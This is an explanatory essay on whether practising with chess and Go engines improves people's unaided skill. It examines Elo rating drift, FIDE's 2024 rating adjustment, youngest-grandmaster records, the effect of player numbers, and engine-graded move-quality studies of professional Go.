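# Does practice with AI raise human skill? The evidence from chess, mathematics and other fields

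## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

AI-assisted practice is training in which an AI plays against a learner, checks their work, gives hints or shows better solutions. Chess players have done it longest. Chess computers became widely available in Western countries from 1977, according to Gaessler and Piezunka's *How AI training can elevate human skill and performance* (2023). Players of the board game Go took up strong programs about forty years later.

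Most arguments about the value of practising with AI start from chess, and they usually go like this. In the 1990s a computer beat the world champion. Chess players then trained with similar programs, and they now play better than any earlier generation. People in other fields should therefore improve too, once they practise with AI that outperforms them.

Whether practice with AI raises human skill depends on how well people perform afterwards without AI help, which is their unaided skill. This can differ greatly from how well they perform with AI. A student who gets full marks using a chatbot may have learned a lot or nothing.

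### How machines overtook the best players

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who won the world title later that year, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and beat them all. In February 1996 he lost a game to Deep Blue, which IBM had built for the purpose, but won the match 4–2. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions. IBM's history of the project, *Deep Blue*, gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions per second.

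Nobody could practise with Deep Blue, which IBM retired after the match. Learners used programs on their own computers, which were much weaker. According to *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026), the best chess engines (programs that evaluate positions and find strong moves) on ordinary 1996 hardware had a rating of roughly 2300, when Kasparov's was just under 2800. The gap closed over the next decade. The last known human win against a top program in normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. A year later Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost 4–2 to a program on a commercially available desktop computer, and by 2009 a mobile phone could play at grandmaster level. Stockfish, the best-known engine today, has a rating near 3700.

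AI overtook different chess players at different times. An average club player probably met a stronger machine at home in the 1980s, and the world champion about twenty years later. Most learners therefore already had a machine that could beat them before superhuman AI (a system that reliably beats the best humans at a task) arrived, and any comparison of players before and after its arrival has to account for this.

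In Go the change was much more abrupt. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took the 37th move of the second game for a mistake, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours from the rules alone and beat the Stockfish of the time. Go players did not have AlphaGo at home either, but from 2017 onward they had open-source programs of superhuman strength.

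### The Elo rating

The ratings quoted above are Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number, updated after each result, that predicts a player's score against other rated players. Suppose player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B. Counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the expected score is one half. If A leads by 100 rating points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and E is 1/1.56, or about 0.64, so A should score about 64 points over a hundred games. The expected score is about three-quarters with a lead of 200, about 90 per cent with 400, and 99.7 per cent with 1,000. The home program of 1996, rated 2300, should have scored about 95 per cent against a club player rated 1800.

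After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The international chess federation uses a multiplier of 10 for top players, so a top player rated 100 points above the opponent gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 1.4 for a draw.

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 300 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. If every player improved by the same amount, no rating would move. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Magnus Carlsen's 2882 as the highest human rating ever and 2795 as Kasparov's rating when he lost to Deep Blue. With those ratings, the formula predicts that Carlsen at his peak would score about 62 per cent against the Kasparov of 1997. But the two men earned their ratings years apart, against different opponents, and the prediction holds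 only if the scale did not change in between. Rating inflation or deflation may have changed it.

Comparing humans with engines is even rougher, because engines earn their ratings mostly in games against each other. At face value, Stockfish's lead of nearly 800 points over Carlsen's peak rating means Carlsen would score about one point in every hundred games.

### What a player does with an engine

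A player gives a chess engine a position, and the engine returns a score and the sequence of moves it predicts for both sides. The score is by convention measured in pawns, so +1.0 means White has an advantage worth roughly one pawn. Go programs usually show an estimated chance of winning for each candidate move. Neither kind of program explains a move in words.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson had the impression from online forums that Go players mainly use their programs to find their biggest mistakes. After a game, the player runs the moves through the program and looks for the points where the score drops sharply. An amateur with a dan grade (the ranks above the beginner levels), commenting under Karlsson's essay, described a more demanding use. The program recommends a move, but the player thinks the opponent has a strong reply that the program's own line doesn't include. The player puts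 that reply on the board, lets the program respond, and sees the reply fail because of one particular stone nearby. Next time the player knows which stone to look for. Players can't test their own ideas this way with only a printed record of AlphaGo's games.

Chess players use engines to prepare openings before a game. Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine, according to TechSpot's account of how elite players now train. Go professionals train daily with KataGo, an open-source program, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice on over 37 per cent of moves, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

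Chess is a useful case because players practise at home with superhuman engines, but tournament rules forbid engines during play. Games are played in public and every result is recorded. Some players cheat, but in principle the results reflect unaided skill.

Memorised preparation complicates this a little. A player who reproduces fifteen engine moves from memory has no help at the board, so those moves count as unaided, but the player may not understand why they are good. The grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical use of the engine's first choice "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays it. This becomes a problem when the opponent leaves the memorised line. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu deliberately chose a move that engines had long rated inferior. His opponent, who had not prepared for it, had to think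 for himself and lost. A fair test of what engine practice teaches would therefore use positions that the player has not seen, as freestyle chess does by randomising the starting position.

### Who makes the claim

In *How Computers Made Humans Better at Chess*, published in Fortune in November 2016 while Carlsen was defending his world title in New York, Morris (2016) wrote that great players had responded to Deep Blue by using computers "to further hone their brains". Morris presented Carlsen's willingness to learn from machines as a possible model for business. The article's evidence is thin, consisting largely of expert opinion that computers had changed the game and a run of seven draws at the start of the match. Morris took the draws as a sign that players were ever more evenly matched, but evenly matched players need not be better. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, instead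 attributed the draws to the depth of preparation that computers allow.

Kasparov has made the claim about himself, saying in MIT Technology Review's *I was there when AI mastered chess* (2022) that he saw chess programs as "necessary tools that would make me better". Yet in the same piece he compares AI to a telescope, which helps people see while they look through it but does not improve their eyesight. Kasparov also invented "advanced chess" in 1998, in which each player consults an engine during the game. A strong result in advanced chess is evidence of how well the player and engine perform together, and by itself does not show how well the human would play alone.

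Even careful writers can confuse unaided skill with aided performance. Gaessler and Piezunka studied tournament games, which people play unaided, and concluded that access to chess computers had made players better. But their article for a general audience ends by suggesting that "humans armed with AI" may soon outperform those without it. That could well be true, but it is a prediction about aided performance, which their chess data did not measure.

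In Karlsson's version of the claim, professional Go play had been on a plateau for decades and improved after AlphaGo, so AI might help people "push through these limits in more domains". Scientific American has also reported that the quality of decisions in Go stayed steady for 66 years and then rose.

### Four claims in one

The argument combines four separate claims: today's best players are better than earlier ones, practice with AI caused part of that gain, both champions and ordinary learners gain from it, and the same will happen in other fields. Each claim needs its own evidence.

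Whether the best players have improved is disputed. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, asks whether chess players are really getting stronger, a question complicated partly by Elo inflation. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, examines the data behind the reported improvement in Go and concludes that AI has had minimal impact on human performance. Settling the question requires a measure that stays the same from decade to decade, which ratings can't provide. A modern engine can, at least in part, because it can grade a game from 1960 and a game from 2020 by the same standard. The usual measure is move quality, or how much a human's move lowers the player's winning chances compared with the engine's best move.

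Even if the yardstick shows a gain, AI may have had little to do with it, since players also have more books, more tournaments and better coaching than earlier generations had. Engines could also help every player who uses them while the standard at the top stays flat, for instance because talented children have chosen other pursuits over chess. A trend at the top is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of practice with AI.

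Karlsson's essay shows how easily an average gain can be mistaken for a gain by everyone. It first said that within a few years of AlphaGo the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players before AI. The writer Gwern pointed out that Karlsson had misread the graph. Karlsson took its band for the spread between the weakest and strongest players, but it showed the uncertainty around the average quality of moves across all players. Gwern compared this to measuring the average Dutch person at 5 foot 9, give or take a tenth of an inch, then concluding that every Dutch person is taller than every American. Karlsson corrected the essay and added that nobody knew how the improvement was distributed, so it might have come from a small group at the top. Professionals are also a poor guide to beginners, because they can tell when an engine's suggestion fits their own play and have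 the time and motive to work out why it is good. To show that ordinary learners benefit, someone has to test them without the AI after they have practised with it.

The last step, generalising from chess to other fields, interests people outside chess but has the least evidence behind it. Soon after the 2018 world championship, Kasparov called chess "a Drosophila of reasoning", after the fruit fly. Geneticists could use the fly to work out principles that apply to other animals because those animals share much of its genetic machinery. Practising chess with an engine has much less in common with training in a call centre, where Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that AI could simulate customer complaints. A chess engine judges positions far better than any human and responds in seconds, games end in undisputed results, and the rules ban engines in competition. A simulated complaint has no correct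 answer to check against, and the employer may let the trainee keep using AI permanently.

Mathematics contests are an intermediate case. The problems have definite answers, and competitors work without help. AI systems have performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2025, and people have begun to say that practice with AI makes young mathematicians better, as they say of chess players. That claim has to be judged on evidence from mathematics.

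### What would have happened without the AI

Suppose a child starts chess at eight, trains with an engine every day and becomes a grandmaster at seventeen. To know what the engine did for her, we would need to see the same child grow up without it, with the same talent, coach and hours of work. This missing case is called the counterfactual. If she would have become a grandmaster at nineteen, the engine saved her two years. If she would have done so at seventeen anyway, it did not get her there sooner, however much she used or liked it.

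Researchers cannot observe how the same people would have performed without AI, so they use comparison groups. They may compare today's players with earlier ones, people who had computers with people who could not get them, users with non-users, or learners randomly assigned to get the AI with learners assigned to go without it. A comparison is useful to the extent that the two groups would have performed alike without the AI.

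The usual problem with the comparison is a confounder, something that affects both the use of AI and the outcome. IBM's history credits India's many chess stars "mainly" to the wider availability of computerised training, and gives no evidence. But a family that gets a computer and an internet connection gets databases of past games and human opponents at any hour, as well as engines. Karlsson thinks the latest young grandmasters reached that level largely by playing ten or more hours of online speed chess a day. If so, Indian players would have improved even if the engines had been useless. A confounder can also hide a real benefit. If students who are falling behind are the ones who turn to AI for help, a good AI tutor will seem to be linked to bad marks.

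Two recurring problems make it hard to tell whether practice with AI raises skill. People who choose to practise with AI tend to be keener than people who don't, and would probably have improved more anyway. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them. People also judge their own learning poorly. Carlsen has played down the role of computers in his early training, while observers see their influence all over his play, but neither view is a measurement of how much they helped him.

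The number of competitors can also grow. Stafford, who credits AI with raising the standard of play, notes in the same article that more people play chess than ever. The best of a million players will usually be stronger than the best of ten thousand, even if nobody has learned any better. Finally, the measurement can change. If a rating scale drifts or an examiner sets easier questions, scores can rise while skill stays the same.

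## Chess ratings, age records and the growing number of players

People who say that today's best chess players are better than earlier ones usually cite the rise in top ratings since the 1970s and the falling age at which children have become grandmasters. The rating and age records both go back more than half a century and come from games that people played unaided.

The record rating rose from Bobby Fischer's 2785 in 1972 to Kasparov's 2851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. Nobody has passed Carlsen's record since, although engines have kept improving. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Carlsen still led the world list in December 2026, but his rating of 2804 was his lowest since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were only 12 points behind. Carlsen's rating was nine points higher than the one Kasparov had when he lost to Deep Blue 29 years earlier.

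Carlsen's ratings are not sound evidence of whether engines make people better. If his 2882 showed a benefit, his later 2804 would show that the benefit had since disappeared, but his rating could have fallen for other reasons. He turned 36 in November 2026 and may be past his peak. His opponents may have caught up with him, in which case his rating could fall while the general standard rises. The rating scale may also have shifted.

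### How a rating scale drifts

When two players with the same multiplier meet, one gains exactly the points that the other loses. The average rating therefore does not rise when players improve in general, and it changes mainly because people join and leave the list. If a girl joins at 1200, improves to 2000 and retires, she has taken 800 points from other players, whose ratings are now lower although they play as well as before. This effect is called deflation. If a man joins at 2100, turns out to be weaker, drops to 1950 and gives up, the 150 points he lost have raised other players' ratings.

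A newcomer can cause deflation even without improving. A boy might receive a first rating of 1200 when he already plays like someone rated 1600. If he plays an established player rated 1600, the Elo formula predicts that he will score 0.09 per game, but he scores 0.5 on average because the two are equally strong. The established player, with a multiplier of 20, loses about eight points per game and becomes underrated too. That player then takes points from others in later games, which spreads the error through the list.

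The international chess federation, FIDE, partly compensates by giving juniors a multiplier of 40, so the boy gains about 16 points while his opponent loses eight. But this adds no points when juniors play each other, as they mostly do. Two children who play each other for a year and both improve can finish with the ratings they started with.

ChessMonitor's *2024 history of FIDE ratings* attributes much of the deflation after the pandemic to young players who had improved without playing in traditional tournaments. If practice at home with engines works, one result should be underrated children who take rating points from adults. Falling ratings among established players are therefore what we would expect if this training were effective, though they have many other possible causes.

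### FIDE's 2024 adjustment

By 2023 the drift was large enough that FIDE asked the statistician Jeff Sonas to examine its rating list. He explained the problem and his remedy in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024). By FIDE's table, a player with a 200-point advantage should score 76 per cent, but in the previous five years of games such players had scored 68 per cent. Players rated about 1000 should have scored 8 per cent against opponents rated 1400, but scored 19 per cent. Between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were only about 60 per cent of the published ones.

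Sonas traced most of this to the formula for a player's first rating. From 2010 to 2013, some newcomers started too low and took points from other players, while others started too high and lost points to them, so the two errors roughly cancelled. From 2015 it became easier to get a rating, and far more people entered near the bottom. Soon the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and players who started there gained the most points in their next games.

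FIDE's remedy took effect on 1 March 2024, as FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced. Every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase of

0.4 × (2000 − rating)

so a rating of 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700, and 1900 became 1940. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400. To stop new players from starting too low, it now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to their first results. About 350,000 people, 85 per cent of the list, gained points overnight, according to Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*.

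The formula raised players' ratings overnight without any change in their skill. A researcher who compared club players' ratings from 2023 and 2025 to see whether a new training tool had helped would find gains of up to 400 points that came entirely from the formula.

Players rated 2000 or more received no extra points, so top ratings did not jump. Sonas thinks that deflation had reached these players as well. Each January from 2010 to 2024, the list held between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher (20,088 in 2024), although the number of weaker players kept growing. He finds it implausible that so few of the newcomers had become masters. According to a consultation document published by FIDE, the deflation had "almost certainly" reached the top 1,000 players.

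That reading is plausible, but the flat count of masters cannot establish it, because the count would also have stayed flat if the newcomers were mostly casual players and the standard near the top had not changed. The poor results of rating favourites are better evidence, because they come from games between the players concerned. They show that the rating gaps between players were too wide, but not whether a player rated 2500 in 2024 was stronger than one rated 2500 in 2010.

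The adjustment did not end the drift either. Sonas's simulations suggested that it would remove about two-thirds of the problem. *FIDE rating changes* (vladchess, 2024) compared the lists for March and October 2024 and found that the players it classed as stable had lost three points on average, while the improvers had gained two.

FIDE has since changed how it calculates ratings for top players. When two players' ratings are more than 400 points apart, FIDE normally treats the gap as 400, which gives the stronger player slightly more points for a win. From October 2025 this no longer applies to players rated 2650 or above, according to Chess.com's *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*. A player rated 2700 who beats one rated 2200 used to gain 0.8 points and now gains about half a point. The effect is tiny for someone who rarely plays such opponents,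 but the top ratings of 2014 and 2026 were calculated under different rules.

### Younger and younger grandmasters

The record for the youngest grandmaster looks like firmer evidence than ratings, because ages are not subject to inflation. Grandmaster is the highest title in chess, and players keep it for life. FIDE now requires a rating of at least 2500 and three "norms". A norm is a result at the level of a 2600-rated player in a tournament of nine or more rounds against sufficiently strong opponents.

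| Player | Year of title | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Bobby Fischer | 1958 | 15 years 6 months |
| Judit Polgár | 1991 | 15 years 4 months |
| Péter Lékó | 1994 | 14 years 4 months |
| Étienne Bacrot | 1997 | 14 years 2 months |
| Ruslan Ponomariov | 1997 | 14 years 0 months |
| Bu Xiangzhi | 1999 | 13 years 10 months |
| Sergey Karjakin | 2002 | 12 years 7 months |
| Abhimanyu Mishra | 2021 | 12 years 4 months |

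Roman Shogdzhiev, an 11-year-old from Russia, may soon break Mishra's record. By late October 2026, he had earned two of the three norms and had eight months left to beat Mishra's age, according to ChessBase's *Second GM norm puts 11-year-old Shogdzhiev on course for historic achievement* (2026).

The record for youngest grandmaster has fallen by 38 months since Fischer, and 33 months of that drop came between 1991 and 2002. Superhuman AI is hard to credit for most of the drop, because programs on ordinary computers overtook the world's best players only around 2005. In the two decades since then, the record has fallen by less than three months. Engines that learn by playing against themselves, such as AlphaZero, arrived in the late 2010s, and the record has changed little since then so far.

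The weaker engines of the 1990s could still have helped, since home computers could already beat most children. The slowdown after 2002 may also reflect a limit on how early a child can learn so much, whatever the method.

However, several other things changed in the same decade. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) attribute the drop in ages to stronger engines, cheap personal computers and the internet together. Their paper examines 11.6 million decisions by elite players, but this claim rests on the ages and the timing, which cannot separate three causes that arrived at once.

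### What else changed

The grandmaster title has become easier to pursue, and probably easier to get. Fischer earned his in 1958 by qualifying for the Candidates Tournament, a route open to a handful of people every few years. A talented child can now enter one norm tournament after another, as Mishra did for months in Budapest in 2021, with a parent who could stay with him. Fraser reports in *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book* that the number of grandmasters has more than tripled since 1997. Since the title depends on a rating of 2500, inflation in the rating scale makes it easier to earn and deflation makes it harder.

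Children also start earlier and play far more. A promising player in a small town in 1980 might have met a few strong opponents a month. Today's children can play online, and Karlsson gives online play most of the credit for the latest young grandmasters.

Databases of past games may have mattered as much as engines. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci point out that players once had to learn from books and coaches, but electronic collections of games appeared in the 1980s and became widely accessible through computers and the internet. They give Carlsen as an example, because Norway had little chess history before he became the best player in the world. Studying with a database is computer-aided training but not AI-assisted practice, because the database records the moves people played without evaluating them.

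Coaching is another possible factor, and it is harder to measure. Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan won the 2026 Candidates Tournament, earning the right to play Gukesh Dommaraju of India for the world title. Fraser credits AI with changing how such players think, but also describes Sindarov's training camps, where he works at the board without a computer for eight hours a day, for up to two weeks.

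The rise of Uzbekistan and India shows how hard it is to separate the effect of practice with AI from that of a growing number of players. ChessBase's *FIDE Ratings* (2026) for October listed three Uzbek players, Sindarov, Nodirbek Abdusattorov and Nodirbek Yakubboev, among the main gainers after the Chess Olympiad. In early November the same three took the top three places in ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026), which rates players on the quality of their moves, and two Indians were among the next four. India had no grandmaster until 1988 and now has more than 80.

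Engines alone cannot explain why these countries rose and others did not, since Stockfish is free everywhere. Engines may have mattered more where good coaches were scarce, because a strong engine provides part of what a child in Moscow could once get from a trainer. But India also has 1.4 billion people, so when chess becomes popular there, many more talented children take it up.

### How a larger field produces a better champion

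If the playing strength people eventually reach follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), we can calculate how much a larger number of players raises the standard at the top. Distances from the average are measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

Now let n people take up chess. Write Φ(y) for the share of people whose strength is below some level y. The chance that all n of them are below y is Φ(y) multiplied by itself n times, or Φ(y)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the level that the best player is as likely to exceed as to miss:

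y = Φ⁻¹(0.5^(1/n))

If strength follows a bell curve, the median strength of the best of 1,000 people is 3.198 standard deviations above the average, the point below which a share of 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.9993, of people fall. *Variation in male and female Olympic performance II* (Cook, 2008) gives medians of 3.811 for 10,000 people and 4.346 for 100,000. The average strength of the best player is slightly higher than the median because the best is occasionally exceptionally good. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several ways to compute this average, which is about 3.2, 3.9 and 4.4 standard deviations for the three group sizes.

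Suppose, for illustration, that all players have had the same training and that the standard deviation is 200 rating points. The best of 10,000 players would then be about 120 points stronger than the best of 1,000 and should score about two-thirds of the points in a match between them. The best of 100,000 would be roughly another 105 points stronger. For comparison, Carlsen's peak rating was 87 points higher than Kasparov's rating in 1997.

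FIDE's rating list had close to 50,000 players in October 2006 and about 420,000 in March 2024. If the newcomers had been as talented and as serious as everyone else, this growth would have raised the expected rating of the best player by just under half a standard deviation, or about 90 points on the assumption above. The true effect must be smaller, because much of the growth came from weak players who would not have qualified for a rating in 2006, and the most gifted children in countries with a strong chess culture probably already played. New casual players in those countries add little at the top, but children taking up chess in a country where nobody used to play may add a great deal.

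Computers may also have drawn more people to chess, for instance through online play. This could have produced a better champion without making any individual learner better.

### The argument over participation

Psychologists worked out this effect to explain why some groups dominate chess. Charness and Gerchak (1996), in *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, showed that for several common distributions the expected best performance rises by about 0.7 standard deviations each time the group becomes ten times larger. They found that the gaps between the best male and female players, and between the best players of some countries, were very close to the gaps expected from group size.

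In *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009), Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues compared the 100 best men and the 100 best women in Germany, where many more men than women play. They concluded that the difference in numbers would produce 96 per cent of the rating gap between the two groups. If that is right, a difference in numbers alone can create a gap at the top that looks like a difference in ability or training.

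ChessBase's *(Why) are men better chess players than women?* describes an analysis by Bruno Wiesend that disputes the 96 per cent figure. He argues that the calculation relied on statistical approximations that do not hold for these data. If he is right, the 2009 method does not show that participation rates account for the gap.

Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, accepts that numbers matter but thinks that the spread of ability matters more. He used the ratings of all 15,424 active players rated 2100 or higher in January 2026, of whom 14,671 were men and 753 were women. Typical ratings in the two groups were close, with medians of 2211 and 2198, but the men's ratings were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 120 against 98. The expected best is roughly

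average + σ × √(2 log n)

where σ is the standard deviation and log is the natural logarithm. The number of people is inside both a logarithm and a square root, so its effect grows slowly, while σ multiplies the whole term.

Hjort compares two groups with the same average and standard deviations of 15 and 16. He writes that the group with the smaller spread needs to be only 15 per cent larger to produce an equally good best performer. But by his own formula, the logarithm of the group's size has to be about 14 per cent larger. If the group with the larger spread has 100,000 people, the other needs nearly 490,000. The correction strengthens his point, since a small difference in spread can outweigh a large difference in numbers.

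His data, however, include only players who had already reached 2100, and who gets that far depends on encouragement, money and coaching. Any of these could cause a wider spread among those players.

The dispute is about men and women at one point in time, but it also matters for the history of chess. Everyone involved agrees that a larger field tends to have a better champion, but not on how much better. Until that is settled, nobody can subtract the effect of the growing number of players from sixty years of records and attribute the rest to training.

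The spread of ratings is another complication, because practice with engines could itself widen it. Suppose a small group of dedicated teenagers uses engines intensively and gains 150 points of real strength, while casual players gain nothing. The average rating would barely move, but the top ratings would rise sharply. The same pattern would appear if the teenagers had instead played more games, or if their parents had paid for better coaches.

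### An earlier dispute over the same evidence

Average intelligence test scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, and psychologists disagreed about whether people had become more intelligent or only better at tests. Howard, who later reviewed whether chess players are really getting stronger, looked for evidence outside the tests. In *Preliminary real-world evidence that average human intelligence really is rising* (1999), he pointed out that the best chess players were getting younger. This fitted his hypothesis, because rising intelligence should allow more children to reach the top early.

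Gobet, Campitelli and Waters replied in *Rise of human intelligence* (2002) that changes within chess could explain the younger champions without any change in intelligence. Howard's inference is valid only if everything else that affects a young player's progress stayed the same, and in the 1990s very little did. Databases, online opponents and a larger pool of players would all have lowered the ages of top players even if children's intelligence had not changed.

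Howard attributes the falling ages of top chess players to rising intelligence, while the popular argument about AI attributes them to engines. Each picks one cause from many possible ones. The two explanations make different predictions about children without computers. Rising intelligence should have helped these children as much as anyone else, whereas engines should have helped them much less or not at all. Record books can't test this because they give each champion's age and title date but not whether the champion had a computer at home.

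## Move quality in Go and chess before and after superhuman AI

Ratings and age records depend on who else was playing and under what rules, so they cannot settle whether people play better than they used to. The moves are a better record. Archives hold more than a century of professional Go and chess games, and one engine for each can grade them all. If practice with AI improves unaided skill, professionals' average error per move should shrink once they have strong programs to practise with.

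Go is the easier case to start with, because superhuman programs arrived there within about two years and not gradually, as in chess.

### How an engine grades a move

Suppose Black is about to play move 21 of a game from 1974. The engine finds the move it rates best and estimates that Black would then have a 52 per cent chance of winning. It puts Black's chance after the move the professional actually played at 49 per cent. The professional's move therefore cost 3 percentage points. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, call this cost the Human-AI Gap:

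Δ = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the human's move)

where V is the engine's estimate of the mover's winning chances. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, use the same difference turned upside down. Their Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the cost, so the move in the example scores 97 and a move that matches the engine's scores 100.

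A cruder measure is how often a player's move matches the engine's first choice. It treats a move that loses 0.2 points and a blunder that loses 30 as equal failures. The match rate also depends on the engine and the part of the game. About 40 per cent of the professional moves that Shin and colleagues graded matched the engine's choice, but they graded only the first 60 moves of each game. Digital Watch reports a rate of just over 37 per cent for Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player. The two figures can't be compared directly, since that would make him worse than the average professional.

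The Korean professionals in Shin, Kim and Kim's study lost an average of 3.5 percentage points of their winning chances per move between 2014 and 2020. The median loss was 1.7 points, because a few bad moves pull the average up. Over the first 150 moves of each game, winners lost 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88. Each side makes about 75 of those moves, so the difference adds up to roughly a third of the total winning chances.

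The researchers also tested the measure on a known case of cheating. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an AI program in an online tournament game, and she confessed two months later. Over the first 50 moves of that game, her moves lost an average of 1.0 point each, compared with 2.4 in her other 51 professional games. The measure detected the AI's help, but her results would have been the same if she had understood every move or memorized them all beforehand.

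### Where the grades can mislead

An engine's "winning chance" is roughly the chance of winning if players of the engine's strength finished the game. A position can be good for an engine but bad for a person who cannot find the one continuation that keeps it good.

Grading different positions can also reverse a result. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points of territory, according to the open-source engine KataGo. They compared 200 professional games played since 2016 with 200 games from computer Go tournaments.

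| Share of moves that were errors | All positions | Positions still in the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Tournament programs | 21.0% | 2.1% |

When Cerioli and colleagues counted only the part of each game in which both sides still had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, the programs made fewer than half as many errors as the humans. Over all positions, the programs seem to make four times as many errors as the humans, but many of these are harmless. A program with a safe lead gives up territory to avoid risk, and a program in a lost position keeps trying hopeless invasions when a human would resign.

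The two studies by Shin's group grade moves by winning chances, which has the opposite weakness. A player with a 1 per cent chance of winning cannot lose more than one percentage point, however badly he plays. Games that become one-sided early therefore look more accurate than close ones. The problem is smaller at the start of a game, where most of the Go evidence comes from.

Engine evaluations can also be wrong or biased. Cerioli and colleagues note that certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead neural evaluators, and that a reference engine may favour programs built like itself.

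### Seventy-one years of professional Go

Shin and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo to simulate 10,000 possible continuations of each move. They then took each player's median move-quality index for each year and estimated the trend over time, with a separate baseline for each player.

Those constants address the difficulty with growing numbers of competitors. If stronger newcomers replaced weaker veterans, the average move would improve even though no individual had learned anything. With a constant for each player, the trend comes from comparing each player's moves in different years.

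The quality of professional Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, which surprised the researchers, who had expected gradual improvement. The only exception they mention is a slight rise and fall in the quality of the first ten moves during the 1980s. Move quality rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became public in 2017.

To measure the novelty credited in the study's title, the researchers looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. If an earlier game had the same first nine moves but none had the same first ten, the tenth was the novel move. Their Novelty Index is 60 minus that move's number, or 50 in this case, so earlier novel moves score higher. As the database grows, novel moves should come later and the index should fall. It did fall until superhuman AI arrived and professionals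 began to play novel moves earlier.

The researchers then compared how much novel and other moves improved. The table, computed from their regression, shows average move quality in percentage points of winning chance, relative to an ordinary move before AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

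Novel moves used to be 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones, and the difference has almost vanished. But each game has only one first novel move among the 60 the study covers. Its extra improvement of about 0.5 points adds less than 0.01 points to the average gain per move, so nearly all of that gain came from ordinary moves. Novelty might still matter indirectly, for instance if leaving a known sequence early leads to positions that modern players handle better. The regression does not test this, and the researchers list the causal link from novelty to quality as an open question.

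A gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to about 18 points over the first 60 moves, since each player makes 30 of them. By the engine's estimate, a player with that advantage over an opponent of the older standard would have roughly a 68 per cent chance of winning at move 60, instead of 50. The lead is worth less to human professionals because they make so many errors later in the game.

### Memorised sequences

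A professional could have achieved the same rise by memorising what an engine plays. Shin and colleagues ran several tests of this explanation.

First, they removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining 60 per cent also improved, which rules out the simplest kind of copying. But an engine displays several good candidates for each position, so the remaining moves could still include memorised ones, such as the second-best move or another program's top choice.

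Second, they split the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left every sequence in the database, so a player could hardly have memorised the right reply to the whole board. Quality still rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. This is better evidence of understanding, but a new position on the whole board may contain a familiar one in a corner. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, some of which run past twenty moves. A professional at move 35 may therefore be playing a corner sequence he studied with an engine, even though the position on the whole board is new.

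Third, they found that replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line also improved. A player who had memorised only the main line would not know how to reply, so this is evidence against rote learning alone as the explanation. However, players who practise with an engine also study the likely departures, as the amateur commenting under Karlsson's essay did.

To check novelty separately, the researchers generated 600,000 moves from games between AI programs and added them to the database as if people had played them just before 2016, so that human moves copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. They conclude that memory cannot be the whole explanation, and these tests support that. How much of the gain comes from memory remains unknown. Memory and skill are also hard to separate in professionals, because choosing the right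 corner sequence for the rest of the board is itself a skill.

### Watching AlphaGo and practising with Leela Zero

The earlier study by Shin, Kim and Kim covers fewer years but has a better design. It used Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, to grade 1.3 million moves from the games of 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. That period includes both AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the public release of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017. After the match, DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself but never released the program, so professionals could only study its moves and argue about the reasons for them. Leela Zero and the similar programs and study tools that followed let players test their own ideas against a superhuman program.

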